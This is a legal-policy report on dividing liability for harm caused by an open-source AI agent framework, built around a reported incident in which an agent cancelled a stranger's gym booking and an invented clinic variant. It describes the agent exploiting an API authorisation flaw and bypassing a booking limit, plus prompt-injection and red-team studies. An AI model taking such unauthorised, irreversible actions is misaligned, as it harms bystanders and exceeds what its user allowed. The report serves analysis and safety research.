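# Who Pays When an Open-Source AI Agent Causes Harm: Dividing Liability Between Model Providers and Framework Builders

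## The parties, the basic law and a gym waitlist

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to do things such as send email or book appointments, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Usually one company trains the model, an unrelated developer writes the software that connects it to accounts and websites, often for free and in public, and a third person installs that software and gives the agent a job. If the agent injures someone with no connection to any of them, the law has to decide who pays. In the United States the answer comes mainly from tort law, the rules on when one person must compensate another for an injury. In the European Union a new product liability directive applies from 9 December 2026. Judges and legislators developed most of the older rules with cars, machines and their parts in mind, and how well those rules fit free software that runs on another company's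 paid model is an open question.

Four roles matter in this report. The *model provider* trains the model and supplies it, either as a hosted service or as downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The *framework builder* writes and publishes the agent framework (also called a wrapper or harness), which gives the model its tools, memory, accounts and permissions. The *deployer*, which can be a hospital or an individual, installs the framework, connects it to a model and accounts, and runs the agent. The *bystander* is the injured person, who has no contract with the other three.

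### The gym incident

On 10 August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported on a man it identified only as Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products to businesses. He had been experimenting with OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and asked his agent to book him into a popular gym class. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* gives the fullest retelling of the ABC report. The model was Anthropic's Claude, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) gives the version as Opus 4.6. SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, which preserves a BBC report, gives the same version and adds that this happened in April and that Andrew gave his orders through WhatsApp.

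The agent first found that it could book classes weeks or months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for another class that week and asked the agent whether it could move him to the top. It replied that the booking system's API, the interface other programs use to send it commands, had "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations". It had tested this by cancelling the place of the first person on the waitlist, which moved Andrew up to third.

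Andrew told the agent to undo the change, but it could not. According to The Next Web, the booking system rejected attempts to make a reservation or join a waitlist on another user's behalf, and only the cancel command lacked this check. The stranger would have to rejoin at the back of the queue. Andrew then had the agent draft an email reporting the flaw to the software's supplier, and approved it. Nobody seems to have told the stranger, who appears in the record only as a user ID. The supplier told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters, and Anthropic did not respond to the broadcaster.

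Accounts differ on whether the agent cancelled the booking before or after Andrew asked to move up, a fact that a lawyer would want early. One Next Web article says the cancellation happened before he asked for anything. The outlet's other article, *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*, puts the request first, as do the BBC's version and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). The ABC passage, which the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI Genie in the Wild*, does not settle the order. In it, Andrew asks, and the agent then reports that it has removed someone while testing what it could do, but the passage gives only the time of the report, not of the cancellation. The booking system's logs would presumably show which came first.

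The order matters most for Andrew. If he asked first, an opponent can argue that he wanted a result the gym offered no legitimate way to get, and that he should have wondered how the agent would achieve it. If the cancellation came first, he had asked only for a class. Either way, he did not tell the agent to remove anybody. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, said in its notice on the incident that the user "didn't explicitly approve" the removal and that the agent could not reverse it (ASD, 2026).

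The story also rests almost entirely on Andrew's word and his screenshots. He has deleted his blog post about it and declined to speak to the BBC. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, noted that many people were sceptical because he makes his living from AI products. That is a fair reason for caution about the details, but it matters less for the law, because nothing in the account is technically unusual and researchers have since recreated the task in a laboratory.

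### Who made OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025 under the name Warelay, and it became OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. Two weeks later Steinberger wrote that he had never expected his "playground project" to attract so much attention, that he was joining OpenAI, and that the software would move to a foundation. According to OpenClaw's announcement, that foundation is now an American non-profit with a full-time staff, OpenAI is among its major donors, and Steinberger still makes the technical decisions. The code carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change or sell the software and disclaims liability for it.

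No sale takes place when someone like Andrew starts using OpenClaw. Under the project's *Getting started* instructions, the user runs an installer script from its website, then uses a set-up wizard to choose a model provider and enter an API key, the credential that lets the framework send requests to the model on the user's account. The framework runs on the user's own machine, so on the evening in question it was running on equipment under Andrew's control, while the model ran on a hosted service and the booking system ran elsewhere. The project's security guidance assumes "one trusted operator" for each installation, meaning that it is a personal assistant that answers to one user.

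The framework builder is harder to identify than it first appears. The foundation announced itself only after the April incident, so a claim about the April version would require working out what Steinberger, the volunteer contributors and the foundation are each responsible for. Large companies have also started to build on the code. OpenClaw lists Nvidia's NemoClaw, which bundles the framework with Nvidia's own open models and a secure runtime, and Microsoft's Scout, an office agent. A victim of one of those products would have a much richer defendant to sue.

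OpenClaw is not Anthropic's product, but The Next Web reports that Anthropic cut Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in April because of the cost of running it. Anthropic therefore knew that people were running its model inside this framework, and it would struggle to argue that this use was unforeseeable.

### The possible defendants

"Software is not a legal person," the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney told the ABC, so the agent itself cannot owe anyone money. According to The Next Web, Delaney listed four parties who might: the person who gave the agent its job, the designer of the agent software, the model's developer, and the operator of the flawed booking system. Delaney said much would depend on what the user authorised, which risks were reasonably foreseeable, and whether the conduct took place in trade or commerce. Delaney was speaking about Australian law and called this an unknown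 area of it.

Each party on the list has been blamed by someone. The security researcher Florian Roth blamed Andrew, who had asked for first place when the gym offered no feature that could give it to him. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of IT at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that OpenClaw gives a model tools and API access "without strong guardrails". Steinberger answered in the same article that any harness could have done this, and that the newest models from the top labs will usually reject such behaviour. He thereby shifts responsibility for prevention to the model provider, but he also concedes that a framework can leave prevention to the model, which is awkward for a framework builder if a court thinks the framework should have had its own check.

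The fourth entry covers two parties outside the agent's supply chain, the gym and the company that wrote its booking software. The software already checked authorisation on two commands, so its maker knew how to write the check but had left it off the third. A defendant from the agent's side would certainly raise this, but would not necessarily avoid liability by doing so, since the law often treats two careless parties as causes of the same injury.

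### The clinic case

The gym incident would make a weak lawsuit. The stranger lost a place in a queue for an exercise class, and tort law mainly compensates injury to people and damage to their property. American courts in particular rarely allow a product liability claim for purely financial loss, let alone for inconvenience. Testing the rules requires a case in which the same conduct causes a real injury.

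The *clinic case* is an invented variant that supplies one. A deployer running OpenClaw with a hosted Claude model asks the agent to get him an earlier appointment with a specialist. The clinic's booking software has the same flaw as the gym's, and the agent cancels a stranger's appointment without asking him. The patient finds out only when she arrives. She waits six weeks for another appointment, and in that time her illness does lasting damage that prompt treatment would have prevented. She has never used OpenClaw and has no agreement with Anthropic or the deployer. She can prove all of this, including that the delay caused the damage, which would be disputed in a real medical case. She sues in the United States or, under the new rules, in the European Union.

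### Negligence

She has two main routes to compensation, and negligence is the older. She must show that a defendant owed her a duty of care, that the defendant failed to act as a reasonable person or company would, that this failure caused her injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. Because negligence depends on the defendant's conduct, a defendant who took reasonable care is not liable, however badly the patient was hurt.

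What counts as reasonable depends largely on cost. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the idea as an inequality: leaving out a precaution is careless when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the injury without it, and L the size of the loss. Take some made-up figures for the clinic case. Suppose one booking task in 100,000 ends in an injury worth $200,000. The expected loss is then $2 per task. If a prompt that asks the deployer to approve each cancellation would stop half of those injuries, it saves $1 per task, and the ten seconds that it takes him to answer cost perhaps ten cents. On those figures the prompt is worth having, and its absence looks careless. The formula does not say whose carelessness it was. The framework builder could have written the prompt into the software, and the deployer could have insisted on one before letting an agent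 loose on a medical booking system.

Fault may be easier to prove than the complexity of AI models suggests. "Courts need not always pierce the black box to assign liability," the Drexel law professor Anat Lior says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. In her example, a court can infer fault from the event itself when a self-driving car runs a red light. Cancelling a stranger's medical appointment seems similar. But a car usually has one manufacturer, while here the inference would show only that something went wrong among three parties, and the patient would still have to say which of them was at fault. Lior thinks the leading AI labs are often best placed to bear the primary responsibility, with companies that host and deploy models bearing a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

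### Strict liability and the three defects

Strict product liability, the other route, doesn't require proof of carelessness. A business that sells a defective product must pay for the injuries the defect causes, however careful it was. The patient still has to prove that there was a defect and that it caused her injury. She also has to show that the rule covers the model or program, which is doubtful when the model runs as an online service or the program's author gives it away.

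American law recognises three kinds of defect. A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the maker's plan, such as a bottle that leaves the factory cracked. This category fits software badly because every copy is the same, though a corrupted download would qualify. The patient's lawyer might argue that Anthropic meant Claude to avoid harming people, so a Claude that cancels her appointment departs from the plan. The likely answer is that the model behaved as its training made it behave, and that her complaint is really about the training.

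That would make it a *design defect*, a flaw in the plan itself. Many American courts ask the victim to point to a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the foreseeable risk. Some instead ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. For OpenClaw, the obvious alternative is a forced pause before any irreversible action. According to The Next Web, the agent's message to Andrew suggested another, "a dry-run approach rather than a live call". A lawyer could read that message to a jury, but a sentence that a model generates after the event is weak evidence of what its makers could have built.

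The remaining kind is a *warning defect*, a failure to give reasonable instructions or to tell users about risks that are not obvious. The patient would never have seen any warning, so she has to argue that a better one would have changed what the deployer did, for instance by leading him to keep the agent away from other people's bookings.

Liability in the last two categories is not fully strict, because a court deciding whether an alternative design or a fuller warning was reasonable weighs risks against costs, much as it does in a negligence case. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts applying current law will probably not hold AI makers strictly liable, at least where judges regard the technology as useful to society. Victims would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo's condition about usefulness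 fits best with a separate form of strict liability, for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, where judges have traditionally considered an activity's value to the community. His prediction does not rule out a claim for a defective product, but it suggests that the patient's lawyers would also plead negligence.

### Why the chain's contracts do not bind the bystander

The deployer accepted Anthropic's terms when he got his API key, and he took OpenClaw under a licence that disclaims liability. A contract binds only the people who agree to it. The patient agreed to neither document, so neither bars her claim. For the same reason, she usually cannot sue on promises the companies made to the deployer, so she has to sue them in tort.

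Nineteenth-century courts generally held that the maker of a product owed a duty of care only to its own customer. New York's highest court abandoned that limit in 1916, in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.*, where a wooden car wheel had collapsed and injured the driver. He had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with Buick, which had bought the wheel from another company. The court still held Buick responsible because it had put the finished car on the market and could have inspected the wheel. California's Supreme Court extended strict liability to cover injured bystanders in 1969, in *Elmore v. American Motors Corp.*, after a car with an alleged defect crossed the road and struck another car. It reasoned that bystanders need more protection than buyers, who can at least inspect the product or choose a different one.

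One party on Delaney's list, the gym or clinic, may have a contract with the victim. A gym member has normally accepted the gym's terms, and a patient may have signed the clinic's. The clinic's terms could limit what the patient recovers from it, although courts are wary of such clauses in medicine. In 1963, California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had required from a patient on admission. The model provider, the framework builder and the deployer have no such contract with the victim.

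## What each party can prevent while the agent runs

The patient's claim against each defendant depends partly on what that defendant could have done before her appointment was cancelled. An agent acts through *tool calls*, short structured instructions that the model writes and the framework carries out. A single tool call cancelled her appointment. Four parties between the deployer's phone and the clinic each had some control over what happened, and each had different information.

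### From the request to the cancellation

The deployer sends the agent a WhatsApp message asking it to get an earlier appointment. According to *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), OpenClaw's central program, the Gateway, receives the message, matches it to a session, adds the session's stored context and calls the model. Up to this point, only the deployer could have prevented harm, for instance by telling the agent to book only free slots and to ask before changing anything else.

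The prompt then goes to Anthropic's servers, and it usually contains more than the request. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns that files and emails the agent can access may go to the model provider automatically, without the user realising. Anthropic could run a filter, a separate program that scans incoming text for signs of misuse. But a request for an earlier appointment looks harmless, and a filter that blocked it would be useless.

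The model replies with a tool call, in this case a command to cancel a numbered reservation in the booking system. Refusal training should work at this point, and a safety-trained model could instead reply that the appointment seems to belong to someone else and stop there. Anthropic could also scan the reply before releasing it. A reservation number doesn't reveal whose reservation it is, but the framework also sends the model earlier results from the same conversation, and those might.

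When the reply reaches the deployer's machine, it is still only text, and the patient still has her appointment. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing agents over several turns of conversation, describes how the framework checks whether a requested action is valid, executes permitted actions and blocks the others. OpenClaw could pause here and show the deployer the command, but by default it doesn't. Its documentation says that sandboxing is off and that commands run on the host machine "without prompts" unless the user configures it otherwise. The documentation describes a later release than the April version, but IMDA also called the default settings permissive in May.

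Finally, the clinic's booking software receives a request from a logged-in account. The software could reject the request by comparing the login with the clinic's database, which is the only place in the sequence with a reliable record of who owns the appointment. Instead, it cancels the appointment and returns a confirmation, which OpenClaw passes to the model as input for its next step. The same thing presumably happened at the gym. In the message that Willison quotes, the agent told Andrew that the cancellation "actually went through", so text showing a stranger's removal had probably passed through Anthropic's servers before Andrew knew about it, though not necessarily been read by anyone there.

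### Who controls which safeguard

The table covers the runtime safeguards along this route, together with refusal training, which the provider builds in beforehand.

| Safeguard | Who can install it | What it can see | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Model provider | The conversation, including results the framework sends back | The provider; with downloadable weights, anyone able to retrain them |
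| Provider-side filter | Hosted model provider | Each prompt and reply | The provider |
| Account monitoring and suspension | Hosted model provider | One customer's requests over time | The provider |
| Spending limit | Hosted provider or framework builder; the deployer usually picks the amount | Usage and cost | The deployer, up to any cap the provider imposes |
| Approval prompt | Framework builder, or the deployer with an add-on | The exact command before it runs | The deployer |
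| Tool policy | Framework builder writes it, deployer sets it | The name of the tool | The deployer |
| Sandbox | Framework builder, deployer, or a company that repackages the framework | Files, programs and connections the agent tries to use | The deployer |
| Narrow credential | The outside service offers it, the deployer chooses it | The account and the type of action | The deployer, by using a broader one |
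| Outbound proxy | Deployer | Requests leaving the machine | The deployer |
| Logs | Each party, for its own systems | Whatever that party records | Whoever keeps them |
| Authorisation check | Outside service | Who owns the booking | The outside service |

The deployer appears in the last column most often, as one would expect of free software running on his own computer. On some set-ups the agent belongs there too, because by default it has the same file access as the user who installed it and may be able to change its own settings. IMDA therefore advises keeping the kill switch, the network rules and the logs on a separate system that the agent cannot reach. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), Nvidia's NemoClaw similarly seals OpenClaw and its configuration inside a container, an isolated software environment, so that the agent cannot reconfigure itself.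 Nvidia did this without changing OpenClaw's code, which suggests that the original project could have offered something similar.

Several of these safeguards would have done little to protect the patient. A sandbox mainly protects the deployer's files and machine, but the cancellation happened on the clinic's system. OpenClaw's standard sandbox also blocks network access, which would have stopped the agent's commands from cancelling her appointment but also from booking one. A spending limit stops an agent that runs all night, but a single cancellation costs almost nothing. A tool policy is also imprecise because, according to OpenClaw, it filters tools by name and ignores their side effects. Narrow credentials would have helped only if the clinic offered credentials that allowed booking but not cancelling. The clinic's software let anyone with an ordinary patient login cancel any patient's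 appointment, so the deployer could have followed the usual advice about limited accounts and still caused the injury.

An approval prompt fits the case better if the person reading it can understand it. OpenClaw's current version ties each approval to the exact command and refuses to run it if anything changes afterwards. It also denies the command by default when no approval screen is reachable. But a deployer who sees a line of code ending in a reservation number may well click yes. A useful prompt would show that the appointment is not his, which the framework can do only if the booking system has supplied that information.

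Logs can't prevent a first incident, but they may determine the outcome of a lawsuit. OpenClaw's audit ledger records who acted, in what order and with what outcome, but it omits prompts and command arguments, and it keeps entries for 30 days. The ledger entry would not have named the patient's appointment, and it would be gone by the time her six-week wait was over and her doctors could say how the delay had harmed her. Her lawyer would have to look for the session transcript on the deployer's machine, or for records at the clinic and at Anthropic.

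### What Singapore asks of deployers

IMDA's case study, published on 14 May 2026, gives the fullest official list of what a deployer should do. It draws on the experience of two Singapore government agencies and companies including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. Its advice is not binding, but a lawyer looking for evidence of what careful users do would probably start there.

IMDA tells users to run OpenClaw on a separate device or cloud machine, under an account with only the privileges the job needs, and to split work among several agents with limited access. A person should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and system-level controls should enforce that approval where possible, because an instruction in the prompt may be bypassed or "forgotten". The agent should never hold real passwords. Instead, it sends a placeholder, which a separate service replaces with a short-lived credential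 as the request leaves. Outgoing traffic should pass through a proxy that limits which services the agent can contact and how often. Deployers should also move the logs out of the temporary folder, which the computer clears at each restart, and test the safeguards by asking the agent to do things it shouldn't be able to do.

This list is sensible for a company with a security team, but it asks a lot of a man who wants to see a specialist sooner. IMDA says personal experiments and business use call for different levels of protection, and its simpler advice to individuals is to avoid using the open-source version for financial transactions or sensitive personal data, which arguably includes medical appointments. In its notice on the gym incident, ASD similarly told individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and review their actions, particularly where other users might be affected.

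The case study also reports that by late April 2026 a public database listed more than 400 known vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, with over 100 rated high and more than ten critical, although many had since been patched. IMDA wants people to accept the risks of a powerful agent deliberately, not because they overlooked "default configurations". The framework builder chooses those defaults, so deployers can also cite the guidance in their own defence, even though it is addressed to them.

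A deployer's written rules can still help. Willison reports on a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to extract secrets from his OpenClaw agent by emailing it. The agent ran on Opus 4.6, with a few lines telling it never to reveal credentials or follow commands contained in emails. About 2,000 people made some 6,000 attempts, and nobody succeeded. Google suspended the account because of the volume of email, which shows that outside services can also cut off an agent's access. But Irarrázaval knew which attack was coming and wrote rules against it, whereas few deployers would think to write a rule such as "do not cancel other people's appointments".

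### Hosted models and downloadable weights

The clinic case has so far assumed a hosted model, so every step the agent takes requires another request to the provider's servers. The provider can filter each request, compare it with the customer's earlier ones, and slow down or close the account. It can also retire a model version that turns out to behave badly, and customers cannot keep running it. Anthropic cut off OpenClaw in April over cost, but a provider could also cut off a framework that proved dangerous.

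A deployer may instead use downloadable weights. Willison noted in August 2026 that Meta had released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. If the deployer runs it on his own computer, his requests never reach Meta, so Meta cannot filter prompts, suspend his account or consult a log of what happened. If Meta later discovers that the model tends to cancel strangers' bookings, it can publish a warning and a better version, but it cannot make anyone read the warning or install the new version.

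That leaves the work done before release, mainly refusal training, which is also less secure. Training adjusts the weights, and anyone who has them can adjust them again. A user with modest technical skill can retrain an open model to refuse less, or download a copy that somebody else has retrained. The provider could also ship a filter with the weights, but the deployer can choose not to run it.

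However, many people use open models through a cloud company that runs the weights for them. That company has the filters, accounts and logs that the original developer lacks, so it would be another defendant, with much of the control that Anthropic has over Claude. The original developer also chose to give up those controls when it published the weights. The table does not show whether the law should treat that developer as unable to prevent the harm or as having chosen to be unable to prevent it.

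### Aikido's recreation of the gym incident

A party can have a control that does not work. In August 2026 the security company Aikido tested how often the model would misbehave in one version of the gym set-up. The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026) and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) describe the experiment.

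Aikido built an imitation gym website with the two flaws from the original story. Only the web page enforced the seven-day limit on advance bookings, so a command sent straight to the API could bypass it. The cancel command also had no ownership check. The researchers connected Opus 4.6 to one build of OpenClaw (version 2026.4.1, from 1 April) and held ten conversations, totalling 1,130 messages and tool calls. They left the model's "thinking" mode off, so it did not write out extended reasoning before acting.

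The agent bypassed the booking limit in nine of the ten conversations, and in five of them it did so after the first message. In two conversations it also canceled another member's confirmed booking, then stopped on its own. No prompt told it to exploit a flaw. After one cancellation, the model wrote that it shouldn't have tested the command on a real reservation and that "one real member did lose their spot".

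A defence lawyer would quickly find the test's limits. All ten opening prompts directed the model to the site's API or backend, and several mentioned the seven-day limit while asking for regular bookings. Aikido published no comparison with a plain request to book a class, which is closer to what Andrew says he asked for. The researchers said that more reasoning would probably have led to more refusals, and they cautioned against generalising to Claude or to agents as a whole. Ten runs is also a very small sample, and two cancellations in ten give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56%. Aikido was also not neutral about OpenClaw. Earlier in the year it had published Durnas's *Why Trying to Secure OpenClaw is Ridiculous*, which gave "Don't use it" as the first step for using the software safely.

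The result helps the patient mainly as evidence that the gym incident was not a freak event. The Hacker News notes that Anthropic had itself reported "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings" when it released the model in February, though not at a level that changed its decision to release. The test is much less useful for dividing the blame, because Aikido changed neither the model nor the framework. The thinking mode complicates the division further, because if more reasoning makes refusal more likely, the strength of the provider's safeguard depends partly on a setting that someone further down the chain may control.

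### One framework, different models

In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026), Shan, Xin and colleagues at Shandong University ran 47 attack scenarios against OpenClaw with each of six models. The scenarios included commands disguised by encoding, instructions hidden in documents and attempts to reach files outside the agent's workspace. The agent blocked 83% of them with Claude Opus 4.6, 68% with Qwen3 Max, 49% with GPT 5.3 Codex, 28% with Kimi K2.5, 23% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 17% with DeepSeek V3.2. Since the framework stayed the same, the model accounts for most of that spread. The paper concludes that OpenClaw relied mainly on the model for its security.

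The team then added an approval layer that compares each tool call with a list of risky patterns and holds suspicious ones for a human decision. Claude's rate rose to 91.5% and GPT's to 66%, but DeepSeek's rose only to 19%, a gain of one scenario, so this kind of layer did little to help a weak model. The experiment had no real people in the approval loop, so it doesn't show how often a tired user would approve a risky call. The patterns also target actions such as credential theft and mass file deletion, so an ordinary-looking request to a booking site might match none of them.

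The model with the best score here broke the booking limit in nine of Aikido's ten conversations. Shan and colleagues tested whether it would carry out malicious instructions, whereas Aikido gave it an ordinary errand and a badly protected website. Oliver Smith of Aikido suggested that safeguards may be "underreactive to indirect user requests", or that models lose track of the ethical context over a long series of tool calls. A high refusal rate against attackers is therefore weak evidence that a model will respect strangers' interests while running errands.

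### One model, different frameworks

Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite experiment in *HarnessRisk*, keeping the model the same and changing the framework. They tested four models in OpenClaw and two other open-source frameworks, Hermes and Nanobot. The agents got 128 harmless jobs, each with a hostile instruction planted in material such as a web page or a settings file. The researchers ran each job three times and measured how often the planted instruction succeeded.

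| Attack success | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 65.4% | 37.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 65.6% | 55.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 14.8% | 26.8% |

The attack succeeded over four times as often against GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. Averaged across models, the success rate was 55% in OpenClaw, 42% in Hermes and 33% in Nanobot, a spread of 22 percentage points. Averaged across frameworks, it ranged from 24% for MiniMax to 67% for Kimi, a spread of 43 points. In this small group, the choice of model mattered about twice as much as the choice of framework, but both mattered a great deal. MiniMax M3 flagged a risk in 98% of its OpenClaw runs, yet the attack still succeeded in 31%. A framework that acted on those warnings might have stopped some of the attacks.

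Other studies agree that the framework matters but disagree about the direction of its effect. Wang and colleagues ran the model Kimi K2.5 in OpenClaw and in KimiClaw, a cloud service that Kimi's developer built on OpenClaw. Attempts to spread from one machine to others succeeded 8% of the time in OpenClaw and 67% in KimiClaw, even though KimiClaw's web page rejects messages containing certain sensitive terms. They conclude that a framework "is not a neutral wrapper around a model". Each category held only a handful of tests, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

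In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared OpenClaw with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 2,653 tasks in which harmless-looking steps add up to something harmful. Their results don't support the paper's claim that attacks succeeded consistently more often in OpenClaw. Attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 71% of the time in OpenClaw and 25% in Claude Code, but attacks on its successor, K2.5, succeeded 50% of the time in OpenClaw and 78% in Claude Code. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) likewise found that some scientific frameworks made the same model more likely to comply with harmful requests, while others made little difference or reduced compliance.

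*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. Across some 60,000 scored answers from six models, the type of wrapper explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety results, while the choice of test explained 15.1%. Two of the three wrappers made almost no difference on average. But these wrappers only changed how the model received and worked through questions about matters such as bias and truthfulness, and did not give it somebody's login and a live booking system. The finding therefore supports a framework builder whose product only organises prompts much more than one whose product grants permissions and runs commands.

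These results don't give a percentage of blame that a court could use. The attack succeeded 54.7% of the time against GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw. Moving the model to Nanobot lowers that rate by 42 points, which makes OpenClaw look like the main problem. Keeping OpenClaw and switching to MiniMax M3 lowers it by 23 points, so the model looks partly responsible too. Switching to Kimi K2.6 instead raises it by 26 points, which makes GLM's developer look fairly careful. Each side's expert could accurately report whichever comparison from this experiment favors their client.

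The framework comparisons also don't cover cases like the patient's. They tested planted attacks or harmful tasks, and the clinic case involved neither. Aikido studied this kind of failure but didn't vary the model or the framework. A more useful experiment would give the same model the same harmless task in several frameworks, with and without an approval prompt, and count how many other people lost their bookings.

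## Whether product liability applies to a hosted model or to free software

OpenClaw's missing approval prompt and Claude's failure to refuse could each be a design defect, but only if product liability law applies. An American court will ask whether the software is a product, whether the defendant is in the business of distributing it, and whether the patient's loss is a kind that this law compensates. Anthropic's best argument is that Claude isn't a product, since Anthropic never hands over a copy. OpenClaw's builders do hand over copies, so they would do best to argue that they don't do so as a business.

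Each state has its own product liability law. Many courts start from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. The Restatement is not binding unless a court or legislature adopts it.

### Is there a product?

Under section 19 of the Restatement, a product is "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity and buildings, count if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property that the same rules make sense. Services are not products, even when a business sells them. A judge, not a jury, decides whether something is a product, so a defendant can win on this question before trial.

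Software can qualify as a product only by comparison with tangible property, and lawyers disagree about how far that comparison extends. The defence lawyer who blogs as Bexis (2023) surveyed all fifty states and argues that both this Restatement and its 1965 predecessor confine products to physical things. That reading is hard to reconcile with the mention of electricity. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024), a law professor at New York University, argues that courts should ask whether the reasons for strict liability apply to software, above all mass production and the risk of widespread harm, rather than whether software is tangible. The Restatement's commentary allows this approach when the definition gives no clear answer.

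Anthropic would call Claude a service, because it runs the model itself and can change or withdraw it at any time. The patient would answer that courts protect services because a doctor or an architect exercises judgement for a particular client, and nobody at Anthropic exercised judgement about this deployer's request. Claude's reply fits neither definition in a California ruling that Sharkey quotes, which describes a product as a physical article that comes out of a manufacturing process and a service as "no more than direct human action or human performance".

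The distinction between mass-produced and custom software is more useful. The Restatement's commentary takes it from the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute on sales, which treats mass-marketed software as a good and custom software as a service. Sharkey thinks ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini resemble off-the-shelf goods because every customer gets the same underlying model, whereas an agent fine-tuned on one law firm's documents looks more like a service. Courts have reasoned similarly about physical things. An Ohio court held that a one-of-a-kind swimming pool was not a product, and a federal appeals court held that navigation charts were products because every buyer got the same chart.

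On this comparison, OpenClaw and downloadable model weights resemble products because everyone downloads the same files. A cloud version of the framework, such as KimiClaw, would again raise the argument that the software is a service rather than a product.

### Information and commands

Anthropic could also argue that Claude only supplied information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected their product liability claim against the publisher because it considered the book's contents to be ideas and expression, not a product. Other courts had accepted aeronautical charts as products, but the Ninth Circuit distinguished charts from the book because pilots use them as technical tools. It suggested that software that fails to do its job might also count as a product.

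This argument works better for a chatbot maker than for Anthropic in the clinic case. A person can read a chatbot's advice and decide not to follow it, but the clinic's software obeyed the cancel command before anyone read it. The command contained no idea for anyone to consider, so it is more like a thermostat's signal than a page about mushrooms.

### How courts have treated apps and platforms

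Recent rulings conflict. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, by Morgan Mitruka of the California Constitution Center, collects most of the rulings in the table, and Sharkey discusses the Lyft case.

| Ruling | Software | Is it a product? |
|---|---|---|
| *Doe v. Uber* (2020) and *Flores v. Uber* (2022), California state courts | Uber app | No, mainly a transport service |
| *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), Florida state court | Lyft's driver app | Yes |
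| *Ziencik v. Snap* (2023), federal court in California | Snapchat | No |
| *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), California state court | Facebook | No, closer to a service |
| *Social Media Cases* (2023), California state court | Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube | No, a service |
| *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction* (2023), federal court in California | Major social media platforms | Some features can be |
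| *Neville v. Snap* (2024), California state court | Snapchat | Left open, and the claims went ahead |
| *In re Uber* (2024), federal court in California | Uber app | Yes |

The judge in the *Social Media Cases* classified the platforms as services because they are intangible and no two people experience them in the same way. Applying product law to them, the judge wrote, would be like forcing "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". According to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Google made a similar argument to a California court in May 2026, saying that chatbots' changing outputs are not a suitable target for product liability. Mitruka replies that the content varies but the mechanism that selects it is the same for everyone.

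The federal judge in the parallel social media litigation assessed the platforms feature by feature instead of classifying them as a whole. The judge let claims about parental controls, limits on session length and beauty filters proceed because these features resembled the functions of physical goods closely enough. This method would help the patient's lawyers. OpenClaw's missing approval prompt is a separate feature, identical in every copy, and it resembles a missing parental control. A missing filter on Anthropic's servers could be treated the same way.

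A complaint about Claude's training fits less well, because training affects everything the model writes and the patient can show the defect only by pointing to an output. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida federal court treated a chatbot app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about its ideas or expression. Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, attacked that distinction in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He thinks intangible things should never be products, and he argues that nobody can discuss a defect in an app without discussing what the app does. His second objection is strong against a claim about training but weak against one about an approval prompt, because a court can describe the prompt without mentioning anything the model wrote.

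The Lyft ruling may help the patient most, because the victim in that case was also a bystander, a pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver. The pedestrian alleged that the app was dangerous because it made drivers look away from the road to answer its queries. The Florida court accepted the app as a product, largely because Lyft was in the best position to control the risk. It would matter little under that reasoning that Claude runs on a remote server.

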